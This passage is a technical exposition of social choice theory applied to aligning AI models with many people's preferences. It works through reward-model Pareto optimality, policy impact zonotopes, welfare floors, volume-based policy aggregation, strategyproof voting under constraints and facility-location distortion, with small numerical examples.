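Halpern and colleagues note that real reward models often learn their features along with the final weights. Training could then change the features of c and c′ until modest weights separated them, so the theorem for fixed features doesn't apply directly.

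Pareto optimality can still fail with richer rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters, and they conjecture it for transformers of fixed size. But the counterexamples need carefully positioned responses, and more of them as the rewards become more flexible, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A large reward model may therefore respect unanimity on most ordinary datasets, even if some dataset would make it fail. The experiment with the Habermas Machine data doesn't test this, because it kept the features fixed.

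A reward that satisfies both axioms may not produce a good policy, because the axioms concern only the order of the rewards, while training with a KL penalty also depends on their size. The table shows how training with β = 2 would change the odds between pairs of responses in the four-response example.

| Reward | Satisfies both axioms | Odds of c′ against c multiplied by | Odds of a against c multiplied by |
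|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, weights 0.33 and 0.21 | No | 0.998 | 5.7 |
| Weights 0.1 and 0.2 | Yes | 1.002 | 2.2 |
| Weights 1 and 2 | Yes | 1.02 | 2,981 |
| Separate scores | Pareto optimality only | 9.8 | 20 |

Correcting the order of *c′* and *c* with small weights hardly changes the policy. Larger weights help *c′* only slightly and make *a* overwhelmingly more likely than *c*, although a third of annotators prefer *c*. Separate scores have a much larger effect on the unanimous pair. To know whether unanimous preferences affect a model's behaviour, developers therefore need to measure the reward gaps and the resulting probabilities, as well as count reversed pairs.

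## Treating trainable policies as a convex set

A reward model's scores affect people only through the responses that training makes more or less common. A developer can therefore describe each policy by its consequences for people across all the queries it will answer, then choose among those consequences directly. A model can mix policies, for example by giving detailed replies to half of its queries and brief replies to the rest. The consequences of all policies therefore form a convex set, which makes the best policy much easier to find.

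### The impact of a policy

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for models that choose between two responses, y and y′, to each query. As in linear social choice, each person values a response by a weighted sum of its features. If α is the features of y minus those of y′, and θₙ is person n's weights, then y is worth α·θₙ more to person n than y′, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors feature by feature and adding the results. A model with weights θ picks y with probability p = σ(α·θ), where σ is the Bradley–Terry function used earlier.

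A person's *welfare* compares the model with a coin toss between the two responses. It is the average of (p − ½)(α·θₙ) over all queries. Since a person's weights are the same for every query, they can come outside the average:

welfare of person n = θₙ·ψ, where ψ = average of (p − ½)α.

The vector ψ is the policy's *impact*. It has one number per feature, which measures how much more of that feature the policy delivers than coin tosses would. Doubling a model's impact doubles each person's welfare, which isn't true of doubling its weights.

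Suppose half of all queries offer a choice between a detailed reply and a brief one, and the other half between a reply with sources and one without. The feature differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ana's weights are (3, 1), so she cares a lot about detail and a little about sources. Ben's weights are (−1, 2), so he likes sources and slightly prefers brief replies. A model that always gives detail and sources has an impact of (¼, ¼). Ana's welfare is ¾ + ¼ = 1, and Ben's is −¼ + ½ = 0.25. This policy is the *utilitarian optimum*, the one with the highest average welfare, because the average of their weights, (1, 1.5), is positive for both features.

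### Which impacts a model can reach

For any query, p − ½ lies between −½ and ½, so the query contributes a point on a line segment in the direction of α. In the example, the segments run along the two axes, and their sums fill a square from −¼ to ¼ along each axis. Adding line segments always produces a *zonotope*, a convex shape with flat sides that is symmetric about its centre.

A third kind of query, as common as the other two, offers a choice between a detailed reply with sources and a brief one without. Its feature difference is (1, 1), and adding it turns the zonotope into a hexagon. A policy that never randomises can answer the three kinds of query in eight ways, six of which correspond to the hexagon's corners. The other two have no impact. One of them gives detail and sources when queries offer them separately, but gives neither when a query offers both together.

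A model with two weights can't set three probabilities independently, so it isn't obvious that it can reach every point in the hexagon. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can reach every point in the interior. To find the weights for a target impact v, a developer can maximise

θ·v − average of [log(1 + e^(α·θ)) − ½α·θ].

The gradient of this expression is v − ψ(θ), so at the maximum the model's impact equals the target. If the target is inside the zonotope, a maximum exists because the second term eventually outgrows the first in every direction that affects the model's choices. The weights are then unique, apart from changes that affect no query. If the target is on the boundary, the two terms grow at the same rate in some direction. The impact then gets closer to the target as the weights grow, but never reaches it.

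The utilitarian optimum lies on the boundary unless people's weights cancel out on every query, so the size of the weights matters. A model with Ana and Ben's average weights, (1, 1.5), loses 43% of the best possible average welfare because it often picks the worse response by chance. Multiplying the weights by five reduces the loss to 0.6%. The multiplier must be larger if people are, on average, almost indifferent about some query. Practical limits on the size of the weights, such as a penalty for leaving the reference policy, may then keep the model away from the optimum.

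### One model in place of a lottery

A developer who wants to give everyone equal influence could find each person's ideal policy and, for each query, follow the ideal policy of a randomly chosen person. This lottery is called a *random dictatorship*. Nobody gains by misreporting their preferences under it, but in the worst case it achieves only a tiny share of the best possible average welfare. Ana's ideal policy has an impact of (¼, ¼). Ben's gives sources but never detail, so its impact is (−¼, ¼). An equal lottery between them has an average impact of (0, ¼), which gives Ana 0.25 and Ben 0.5.

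Running the lottery would require a separate model for each person. But the zonotope is convex, so it contains the average of the ideal impacts, and a single model can match that average. Suppose Cara joins Ana and Ben. Her weights are (1, −2), so she wants detail but no sources. Two of the three people now want detail and two want sources. The lottery's average impact is (1/12, 1/12), which is inside the square, and a model with weights of about 0.69 on each feature matches it exactly. That model includes each feature two thirds of the time.

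Without Cara, the target (0, ¼) is on the edge of the square. Ana and Ben both want sources, so their lottery never omits them, but any model with finite weights sometimes does. Weights of (0, 5) give an impact of (0, 0.247), and increasing the second weight brings the impact closer to the target.

The single model matches the lottery's average consequences but may not match its answers to each query. With the third kind of query included, two of the three people prefer the first response for each kind, so the lottery picks it 66.7% of the time for each. A model with two weights can't match that rate on all three kinds. The one with the same impact as the lottery gives detail 61.5% of the time when only detail is at stake, gives sources 61.5% of the time when only sources are at stake, and picks the reply with both 71.8% of the time. Everyone's welfare is the same as under the lottery only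 because preferences are linear, so the excess on one kind of query makes up for the shortfall on the others.

### Welfare floors as extra weights

Ben gets only 0.25 at the utilitarian optimum. A developer could guarantee him more by setting a *welfare floor*, a minimum for his welfare. Since welfare is linear in the impact, a floor cuts the zonotope along a straight line (or a flat surface, with more features), and a linear programme can find the best remaining point.

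| Policy | Detailed replies | Replies with sources | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Floor of 0.375 for Ben | 75% | 100% | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Highest floor for both | 62.5% | 100% | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| Equal lottery | 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with floors also maximises a weighted average of welfare without them, with extra weight for people whose floors are binding. Ana and Ben each start with a weight of ½. If Ben's rises by η, the weighted sum of their preferences for detail is ½ × 3 − (½ + η) = 1 − η. This is zero when η = 1, which makes Ben's weight three times Ana's. Detailed and brief replies are then equally good, so the floor determines the share of detailed replies, which is 75%. The extra weight η is also the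 rate at which average welfare falls as Ben's floor rises, so raising the floor by 0.01 lowers average welfare by 0.01.

A floor of zero for everybody is always feasible, because coin tosses give everyone zero. Higher floors may not be feasible together. Ana and Ben could each have 0.4375, but no policy gives both of them 0.5. A developer could also set each person's floor at what the lottery would give them, or allow nobody to lose more than a fixed fraction of their best possible welfare.

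Other linear conditions work in the same way. Under a *public-spirit* constraint, a person accepts a loss relative to some reference policy if

(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × gain in average welfare,

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures the person's public spirit. If the reference policy is the equal lottery, each extra detailed reply costs Ben exactly as much as it adds to average welfare. With γ below ½, he would block every move towards more detail, and with γ of ½ or more he would accept the utilitarian optimum. A developer can also limit how much the rest of the population loses by accommodating any one person. That constraint gives the person less weight relative to others, the opposite of a floor.

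### Why pooled training resembles asking a random annotator

Standard preference training pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. At the best fit, as with the linear rewards described earlier, the errors on each feature cancel out, so the average of pα over the training queries equals the average of mα, where m is the share of annotators who choose y. Subtracting the average of ½α from both sides gives

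ψ = average of (m − ½)α.

Asking a random annotator to answer each query has this effect. The result holds only if the model faces the same mix of queries in use as in training.

It doesn't guarantee that the model follows the annotators on any particular query. In the earlier example with four responses, everyone preferred c′ to c, but the fitted reward put c slightly ahead. The averages still match, because c and c′ have nearly the same features and the choice between them hardly affects the impact. If preferences are linear, this violation of Pareto optimality also leaves people only slightly worse off.

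A randomly chosen annotator may also pick the response they like less. If Ana and Ben choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, Ana picks the detailed reply 95% of the time and Ben picks it 27% of the time, so the trained model gives detail 61% of the time. It gives sources only 81% of the time, although both want them. Ana's welfare is 0.32 and Ben's is 0.25, and both would be better off under the policy with a floor of 0.375 for Ben. If they always chose the response they preferred, and each labelled half of every kind of query, pooled training would approach the equal lottery.

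If developers know who made each comparison, they can do better by weighting annotators differently for different queries. To train a model with Ana and Ben's average weights, they could give Ana 68% of the weight on detail and 42% on sources. In general, they can obtain any weights as long as, for each query, the gap in value between the two responses is no smaller than the smallest gap an individual reports and no larger than the largest. But they would need to estimate individual preferences to choose the weighting.

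### Gains and losses in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these methods on people's choices about who should get a donor kidney, where a charity should deliver food, whom a driverless car should spare (the Moral Machine survey), and which response of a language model is better. The language model comparisons came from Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset and included 2,387 annotators who had each made at least 20 comparisons. A frozen language model converted the responses into vectors, which the researchers reduced to 15 interpretable features. They fitted weights for each person and treated the observed queries as the ones a deployed model would face.

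On Community Alignment, some annotators had negative welfare under the utilitarian optimum, pooled training and the equal lottery, meaning they would have done better with coin tosses. Floors removed these losses by construction, but they also reduced average welfare, and the reduction grew as the floor rose towards zero. Most of the reduction came from a few annotators whose floors were binding. Leaving out any one of them would have benefited everyone else, because the policy could then have moved back towards the utilitarian optimum.

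Some of these annotators may not have had unusual preferences. Fitting 15 weights to as few as 20 comparisons probably gave some people weights that differ from their real ones, in which case a floor protects a preference that nobody holds. When the researchers split each annotator's data in half and used each half to estimate how each person's participation affected every other person, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39.

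The researchers also measured how much average welfare the equal lottery loses compared with the utilitarian optimum. The table lists this loss alongside the average majority margin (the gap between the shares of people who favour each option) and how accurately the fitted weights predict choices the researchers had held back.

| Choices about | Welfare lost by the lottery | Average majority margin | Accuracy on held-back choices |
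|---|---|---|---|
| Donor kidneys | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food deliveries | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Driverless cars | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The lottery loses less when majorities are larger, because it goes against them less often. In return, it spread welfare more evenly than the other methods when people's choices were nearly free of random error. The figure for driverless cars is the least reliable. The fitted weights had an average log loss of 1.005 on held-out choices, worse than the 0.693 from predicting even odds every time, so part of the disagreement in that dataset may be estimation error. The food data came from only 19 people.

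### Linear preferences, fixed features and known queries

The argument depends on people's preferences being linear in the chosen features. If they aren't, two policies with the same impact could give a person different welfare. To test this assumption, Wojtowicz and colleagues added the square of each feature, which clearly improved predictions only in the kidney dataset. In all four datasets, a utilitarian policy chosen as if preferences were linear lost at most 4.0% of the welfare measured with the squares included. The test wouldn't detect a consideration that the features left out, such as whether a reply was true.

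The features must also stay fixed during training. The theorem applies exactly if developers train only a final layer of weights on a frozen network, but only approximately if training changes the features. Richer features let the model describe preferences better, but the violations of Pareto optimality that Hollender and Kraiczy found for polynomial rewards can occur with just two features and three voters.

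The developer must also know which queries people will ask. The policy that guarantees Ben 0.375 gives detail 75% of the time and sources every time. If choices about detail turn out to make up 80% of queries instead of half, the policy's impact changes to (0.2, 0.1) and Ben's welfare falls to zero, although the model hasn't changed. A developer who sets floors would have to keep measuring the mix of queries and adjust the model when the mix changes.

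Average welfare also requires measuring everyone's preferences on a common scale. If Ben's weights were four times as large, (−4, 8) instead of (−1, 2), his ideal policy would be the same, but the utilitarian optimum would switch to brief replies. The fitted scale depends on how consistently a person chooses, so an annotator who answers carelessly is treated as caring less. The lottery avoids this problem because it uses only people's ideal policies, but it also ignores everything else about their preferences.

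### Ranking infinitely many policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid the need for a common scale by using voting rules that depend only on how each person ranks the policies. They study systems that move between states, with each move depending on the current state and the action chosen. A policy's *occupancy measure* d(s, a) is the share of time that the system spends in state s taking action a. If person n gets a reward of Rₙ(s, a) each time, the policy's long-run average value to them is

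Σ d(s, a) Rₙ(s, a).

This is linear in d, just as welfare is linear in the impact. The possible occupancy measures also form a convex set with flat sides. Their entries can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the time spent in each state must match the rate at which the system enters it. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) points out that the corners of this set correspond to policies that never randomise. Dividing the time spent on each action in a state by the total time in that state turns an occupancy measure back into a policy.

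Nobody can list infinitely many policies in order, so Alamdari and colleagues use volume instead of rank. For each person and policy, they calculate the fraction of the convex set's volume taken up by policies the person likes no better than that one. Multiplying a person's rewards by ten does not change this fraction.

Suppose a council parks a rubbish lorry in one of three streets each night, and one resident of each street wants it elsewhere. A policy sets the share of nights the lorry spends in each street. The three shares add up to 1, so the policies form a triangle. If the lorry is in a resident's street for a share x of the nights, the policies that are worse for her form a smaller triangle with sides 1 − x times as long. She therefore prefers the policy to a fraction (1 − x)² of all policies. With an equal split, this fraction is (2/3)² = 4/9, or 44%, for every resident. No policy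 does better for all three, because some street must have the lorry at least a third of the time.

The *max-quantile* rule chooses the policy for which the lowest of these fractions is as high as possible, here the equal split. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves a fraction of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone, regardless of the number of people or their preferences. The proof uses the policy at the set's centre of mass. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For each person, the policies they value the same as the central policy form such a cut, so the central policy is at least as good for everyone as 1/e of all policies.

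The Borda count adds up the fractions instead. The equal split scores 3 × 4/9 = 1.33, but parking in the same street every night scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the Borda count ranks it higher even though one resident bears the whole burden. A third approach, the *proportional veto core*, lets any group veto a share of the policies equal to its share of the population. One way to find an outcome in this core is to let each person in turn remove an equal share of the volume. In the example, the first resident would remove every policy that puts the lorry in her street more than 42% of the time.

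Measuring by volume brings back the problem of duplicate options. Suppose one street has two parking bays and the council lists them as separate actions. The set of policies now has a fourth corner, and policies that often put the lorry in that street take up more of its volume. A given share of nights therefore ranks higher for that street's resident than it did before. The max-quantile rule would park the lorry there on about 53% of nights instead of 33%, although nobody's preferences have changed. A designer therefore has to justify the list of actions as well as the rule.

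### Voting rules in a simulated warehouse

The rules also differ in how hard they are to compute. The max-quantile rule needs only volume estimates and a series of linear programmes. Finding the policy that is ideal for the most people is NP-hard, and so is approximating it well. The complexity of the Borda count is an open question, though mixed integer programming software can approximate the Borda result in practice.

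Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses, each normal, at risk or in an incident. An inspector could check at most one warehouse at a time. In one setting, each of five simulated people cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, each of ten cared about a random selection of warehouses. The researchers scaled each person's losses by a random factor. The table gives the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well, and the Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of people's outcomes. For both measures, the researchers first rescaled each person's outcomes to run from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

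| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Maximising total reward almost ignored one person. Even the rule meant to protect the worst-off produced unequal results, because it compared rewards on different scales. But the test favours rules that ignore scale, since the researchers assigned the scales at random and removed them before measuring the results. If someone's losses were on a larger scale because an incident would really hurt them more, a rule would be right to give them priority.

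The simulation had 243 states and six actions. Sampling policies to estimate the volumes took up to two hours, and each rule then took less than ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues say that systems with more than thousands of people, states or actions will need better algorithms. In a language model, the state includes all the text so far, so the states cannot all be listed. To use volumes there, a developer would first have to describe policies by a few features, as the impact does, and the result would depend on which features they chose.

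## Preventing misreporting when options are restricted

So far we have treated people's reported preferences as their true ones. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Strategyproofness is harder to achieve when the outcomes are restricted, because a vote for one project can then keep another from being chosen.

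### Separate votes when everything is affordable

Suppose the town can afford all three projects and holds a separate majority vote on each. A resident's vote on the bus route then affects only the bus route. If her preferences are separable, whether she wants the route doesn't depend on what else the town builds, so she can't gain by voting against her real opinion.

Other rules besides majority voting are also strategyproof here. The town could require two thirds for the library, or the consent of the neighbours for the playground. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, call such rules *voting by committees*. Each project has a list of groups whose joint support is enough to build it, and extra supporters never make a project lose. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou had earlier shown that these are the only strategyproof rules if every package must be a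 possible result.

Strategyproof rules can still give poor results. Suppose three residents each value a different project at 3 and each of the other two at −1. If the town decides each project by majority vote, every project gets one vote out of three and nothing is built, although building all three would be worth 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 to each resident. No resident can change this alone, but together they can by trading votes. *Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness in Bounded Distributive Lattices* (Savaglio and Vannucci, 2014) shows that for packages of yes/no decisions, a rule can be safe from individual misreporting but not from coordinated misreporting. When outcomes lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, a rule that prevents individual misreporting also prevents coordinated misreporting.

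### How a budget limit rewards a lie

Suppose the town can again afford only two projects, and support for the playground has risen to 60, the same as for the bus route. The library still has 70 supporters. The town uses direct scoring, so it builds the affordable package that matches the most answers. If two packages tie, it chooses the bus route over the playground.

Dana is one of the residents who want all three projects. She values the library at 1, the bus route at 2 and the playground at 3, and she values a package at the sum of its projects' values. Such preferences are called *additive*, and they are always separable.

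| Dana's answer on the bus route | Votes for library, bus route, playground | Package built | Value to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (true) | 70, 60, 60 | Library and bus route | 3 |
| No (false) | 70, 59, 60 | Library and playground | 4 |

Dana wants the bus route, but it competes with the playground for the remaining money, so she does better by voting against it. Requiring every ballot to stay within the budget wouldn't change this. Her favourite affordable package is the bus route and the playground, worth 5 to her. If she votes for both, they tie again and the town builds the library and the bus route, but if she leaves the bus route off her ballot, the town builds the library and the playground.

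Deciding each project separately can also reward lying. In an example from Barberà and colleagues, a group can choose at most one of two projects, x and y, and a project needs the votes of all three members. One member would like both projects but prefers x to y, and the other two vote for y. If she votes for her favourite feasible outcome, x alone, neither project passes. If she votes for y instead, y passes, which she prefers to nothing.

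She gains because her real favourite, both projects, is infeasible. If her real favourite were x alone and her preferences were separable, she wouldn't want y and would have no reason to help it pass.

Earlier papers therefore assumed that everyone's favourite outcome is feasible. *Voting under constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1997) proves that strategyproof rules must then be generalised forms of median voting, which for yes/no questions means voting by committees, and must satisfy an *intersection property*. *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) explains that this property coordinates the separate votes so that feasible ballots always lead to a feasible outcome. The earlier rule that builds every project with more than two thirds of the votes is an example. It is strategyproof if nobody wants more than two of the three projects, but Dana wants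 all three, which violates this condition.

### Splitting a decision into independent parts

The 2005 paper drops this assumption. Its main result depends on how far the feasible set breaks into parts that the group can decide separately. A set of projects is a *section* if the choice among its feasible combinations never affects which combinations of the other projects are feasible. Every feasible set has a unique finest division into sections.

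If preferences are additive, every strategyproof rule is still a form of voting by committees, in which people vote for their favourite feasible package. The number of feasible combinations in each section determines which committees a town can use. The table applies this to a town with four sections.

| Section | Feasible combinations | Strategyproof rules |
|---|---|---|
| A road repair that the law requires | 1 | No vote needed |
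| A new name for a street | 2 | Majority vote, or any other committee |
| Either a bridge, or a ferry with a pier | 2 | A single vote between the two, for example by majority |
| A café, a playground or neither | 3 | One person decides |

When a section has only two feasible combinations, people have no reason to misreport, because their support can only help the one they prefer. If there are three, someone whose favourite has no chance may gain by supporting their second choice instead, and only a dictatorship removes this incentive. The dictator may be a different person in each section.

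The town with money for two of three projects cannot decide on any project separately from the others. The three projects form one section with seven combinations, so any strategyproof rule that can return all seven must let one person choose the whole package. Barberà and colleagues derive the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a special case of the 2005 result, in which each option is a project and the group must build exactly one. The theorem states that if three or more options can win and people may rank them in any order, only a dictatorship is strategyproof.

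Fewer rules prevent misreporting if preferences may be separable but not additive. A resident might welcome both the bridge and the ferry in all circumstances, but prefer the bridge if the town builds a bus route and the ferry if it doesn't. How she should vote on the crossing then depends on the result of the vote on the bus route. Barberà and colleagues prove that if people may have such preferences and at least three packages can win, a rule prevents misreporting only if one person decides everything or if the town can accept or reject each project independently of the rest, apart from any it always builds.

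They also note that a designer who is willing to give up some outcomes can treat them as infeasible. If the council excludes the playground before the vote, all four combinations of the library and the bus route are affordable, and separate majority votes are strategyproof again. With the original votes, the town builds both, which gives 58.3% agreement, the highest of any affordable combination. If the council excludes the library instead, the town builds the bus route and the playground, which gives 48.3%. The council has to decide which project to exclude without using the residents' votes, since otherwise residents might again gain by misreporting.

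### A menu that your own report can't change

A rule is strategyproof exactly when each person always gets their favourite outcome from a *menu* that depends only on the other people's reports. This test comes from Barberà and Peleg (1990), and Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt it to language models.

If a person already gets their favourite from the menu, they can't gain by lying, because a lie can only bring them another item from the same menu. Conversely, suppose a rule is strategyproof, and let the menu contain every outcome the person could bring about with some report. An honest report must give them their favourite from this menu, because otherwise they would gain by submitting the report that leads to it.

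Under direct scoring, Dana's menu contains two packages, the library with the bus route and the library with the playground. She prefers the second but gets the first when she is honest, so the rule fails the test. With separate majorities and no budget limit, a resident's menu contains every combination of answers on the projects where her vote is decisive, with the other projects fixed. An honest ballot gives her the combination she likes best, which follows her real opinion on each decisive project. Under a dictatorship, the dictator's menu is the whole feasible set, and everyone else's contains only one outcome.

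The principle makes rules easy to check but harder to design, because everyone's menus must lead to the same outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has found an explicit description of all strategyproof rules, even for lotteries over a finite list of options, so they look for useful families of such rules.

### Voting on each query

In the earlier example with equal numbers of queries about detail and sources, Ana's weights are (3, 1), Ben's are (−1, 2) and Cara's are (1, −2). These add up to 3 for detail and 1 for sources, so the policy with the highest average welfare always includes both, and Ben's welfare is 0.25. If Ben claims a weight of −5 for detail, the total for detail falls to −1, the model switches to brief replies, and his real welfare rises to 0.75.

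Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the reward for exaggeration by using only the direction of each preference. On each query, a person's weights count as a vote of 1 for the first response or −1 for the second. A function f turns these votes into a number between −1 (always give the second response) and 1 (always give the first). An extra vote for a response must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must settle the query. If α is the difference between the responses' features, person n's welfare is

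½ × average of f · (α·θₙ).

When a person reports their true weights θₙ, each of their votes has the same sign as α·θₙ, so every term in the average is as large as that person can make it. Any rule of this kind, called *voting by issues*, is therefore strategyproof. Ben gains nothing by claiming −5, because −5 counts as the same vote as −1.

The shape of the feasible set makes this possible. The answer to each query can be chosen independently, and the zonotope contains the impact of every combination of answers, so separate votes can never lead to an infeasible policy. The model is in the same position as a town that can afford every project. This would change if a limit linked the queries. If computing costs allowed only half of all replies to include detail or sources, following majorities in favour of both would exceed the limit, and the developer would need a repair rule like the town's.

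The random dictatorship described earlier has the same effect on welfare as one of these rules, the one where f is the average of the votes. The developer may give people unequal chances of being chosen, but must set these chances before seeing the reports. The table compares random dictatorship with a majority vote on each query.

| Rule | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Cara's welfare | Average |
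|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each query | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| Random dictatorship, equal chances | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.11 |

If people could have any preferences over the outcomes, random dictatorship would be the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimity. Majority voting also meets both conditions here because preferences are linear.

Random dictatorship has an advantage if a limit links the queries. Each person's ideal policy would then have to stay within the limit, and their average would too if the feasible set were still convex. The town could likewise draw a resident at random and build that person's favourite affordable package. The result that the town's rule must be a dictatorship doesn't exclude this, because it covers only rules that don't use chance.

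Neither rule takes into account how strongly people feel. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, random dictatorship does worst when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority has a weak preference the other way.

Pooled preference training can have the same effect as asking a random annotator. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, it also approaches voting by issues, and they have no reason to lie. If they choose less consistently, this guarantee is only approximate. Wojtowicz and colleagues contrast their work with that of Kleine Buening and others, who study annotators that manipulate noisy labels and propose an approximately strategyproof training method.

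### A library on a street with few sites

When outcomes lie on a line, limiting the options can make strategyproof rules produce much worse outcomes, though it doesn't force a dictatorship. Suppose the town wants to put its library on a street 1 km long, and every resident wants it as close as possible. If any location is allowed, the town can ask people where they live and choose the median, which minimises the total distance between residents and the library. This rule is also strategyproof, because a resident to the left of the median can move it only by claiming to live to its right, which pushes the library further away.

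If only some sites are suitable, the town can choose the one nearest to the median, with a fixed rule for ties. Walsh (2020), in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations*, notes that this rule is still strategyproof. Suppose only the two ends of the street are suitable. Fifty-one residents live 499 m from the left end, and 49 live at the right end.

| Location of the library | Total distance for 100 residents |
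|---|---|
| The median, if it were allowed | 24.5 km |
| The right end, the better of the two sites | 25.6 km |
| The left end, the rule's choice | 74.4 km |

The shortage of sites adds only about 1 km to the total distance. The rule adds almost 49 km more by choosing the left end, which is only 2 m closer to the residents near the middle. *On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) proves that the total distance under this rule is never more than three times that of the best available site, and that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller ratio.

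If the rule can use chance, the best possible worst-case ratio is 2. Feldman and colleagues achieve it with the *spike* rule, under which each resident votes for the nearest site. The rule orders the votes from left to right and picks one at random, with higher probabilities near the middle. In the example, it chooses the left end with probability 52%, so the expected total is 51 km, or 1.99 times the best total. Picking every vote with equal probability would also be strategyproof, but its worst-case ratio is 3 because it gives people at the extremes too much influence.

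Asking residents for more information doesn't improve these guarantees. Feldman and colleagues find the same ratios for strategyproof rules whether residents name a favourite site, rank all the sites or report their exact locations. If the town could trust the reported locations, it could calculate the best site.

Walsh shows that the effect of limited sites depends on the town's goal. He defines a resident's welfare as 1 minus their distance from the library, measured in street lengths (here, kilometres). The table gives the best worst-case ratios for strategyproof rules that don't use chance. A ratio of 1 means the rule always finds the best available location.

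| Aim | Any location allowed | Limited sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the total distance | 1 | 3 |
| Minimise the longest distance | 2 | 3 |
| Maximise total welfare | 1 | 3 |
| Maximise the lowest welfare | 1.5 | Unbounded |

An example with two residents is enough to show why the last two ratios for distance and welfare differ so much. Suppose the residents live at 490 m and 510 m, the sites are at 250 m and 750 m, and the rule chooses 250 m. If the second resident lived at 1,000 m instead, the rule would still have to choose 250 m. Otherwise, a resident at 510 m could bring the library closer by claiming to live at 1,000 m. The longest distance would then be 750 m, compared with 260 m if the library were at the other site. This ratio is about 2.9, and it approaches 3 as the two original addresses get closer to 500 m. If the rule had chosen 750 m, the same argument would apply with the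 first resident moved to 0 m.

If the sites are at the two ends of the street, then by the same argument a resident can end up 1 km from the library with a welfare of zero, although the other site would have given everyone at least 0.49. No finite ratio covers this case. Minimising the longest distance and maximising the lowest welfare always favour the same site, so the ratio is 3 for distance and unbounded for welfare only because of where zero lies on the scale.

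## Measuring what the restriction costs

In the earlier example of a library on a street with only two suitable sites, the residents' total distance to the better site is 1.04 times what it would be to the ideal location. The rule chose the other site, which makes the total distance 2.9 times what it would be with the better site. An organiser who reports only the product of these ratios, about 3, can't tell whether to look for more sites or for a better rule.

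*Distortion* measures only the part of the loss caused by the rule. It is the worst-case ratio of the value of the best feasible outcome to the value of the chosen outcome (inverted when outcomes are measured by costs). A poor feasible set doesn't raise it, because the best outcome is taken from that same set. If officials allow the town only the playground or nothing, a rule that picks the playground gets a perfect ratio of 1, although building all three projects would match 1.48 times as many answers.

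### A tie that triples the cost

Suppose half the residents live at 0.5 on a street that runs from 0 to 1, the other half live at 1, and the only sites are at 0 and 1. The residents at 0.5 are equally far from both sites. If they vote for 0, the vote is tied. The average distance is 0.75 to site 0 and 0.25 to site 1, so breaking the tie in favour of 0 makes the average distance three times what it would be at site 1. The voting rule causes all of this loss, since no location on the street has an average distance below 0.25. If everyone lived at 0.5, both sites would be 0.5 away, the ratio of their average distances would be 1, and the whole loss would come from the restriction to these two sites.

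No deterministic rule based only on the votes can guarantee a ratio below 3. A town with half its residents at 0 and half at 0.5 could produce the same tie, but site 0 is better there. The rule has to break both ties the same way, so it picks the worse site in one of the two towns. A coin toss gives an expected distance of 0.5 in either town, a ratio of 2. Any other odds give a higher ratio in one of them.

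A majority vote between two options never has a ratio above 3, even when the distances don't lie along a line. Suppose a beats b, and D is the distance between them. At least half the voters are no further from a than from b, so each of them is at least D/2 from b, and the average distance to b is at least D/4. Replacing b with a doesn't increase these voters' distances and adds at most D to anyone else's. The average therefore rises by at most D/2, which is at most twice the average distance to b. On a line, the rules that Feldman and colleagues studied keep the ratios of 3 and 2 for any number of sites.

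### Options drawn from the electorate

The example depends on a site at 0, where nobody lives. If the town drew two residents at random and used their addresses as the sites, each site would be at 0.5 or 1. The average distance would then be 0.25 whichever site won, and the loss would disappear.

Some loss remains in other towns. Suppose 20% of residents live at 0, 30% at 0.5 and 50% at 1. If the choice is between sites at 0 and 1, the residents in the middle again vote for 0, and the town again breaks the 50–50 tie in favor of 0.

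| Sites on offer | Cost of the better site ÷ cost of the best location | Cost of the winner ÷ cost of the better site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Addresses of two random residents (average costs) | 1.03 | 1.17 |

The high-loss contest between 0 and 1 now happens only 20% of the time. But 4% of the time both addresses are at 0, so the town can't choose anything better. In this example, drawing the options from the electorate greatly reduces the loss from the rule and adds a small loss from the limited set of options. The responses that annotators compare usually come from a language model, so they may not be representative in this way.

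### When preferences don't follow distances

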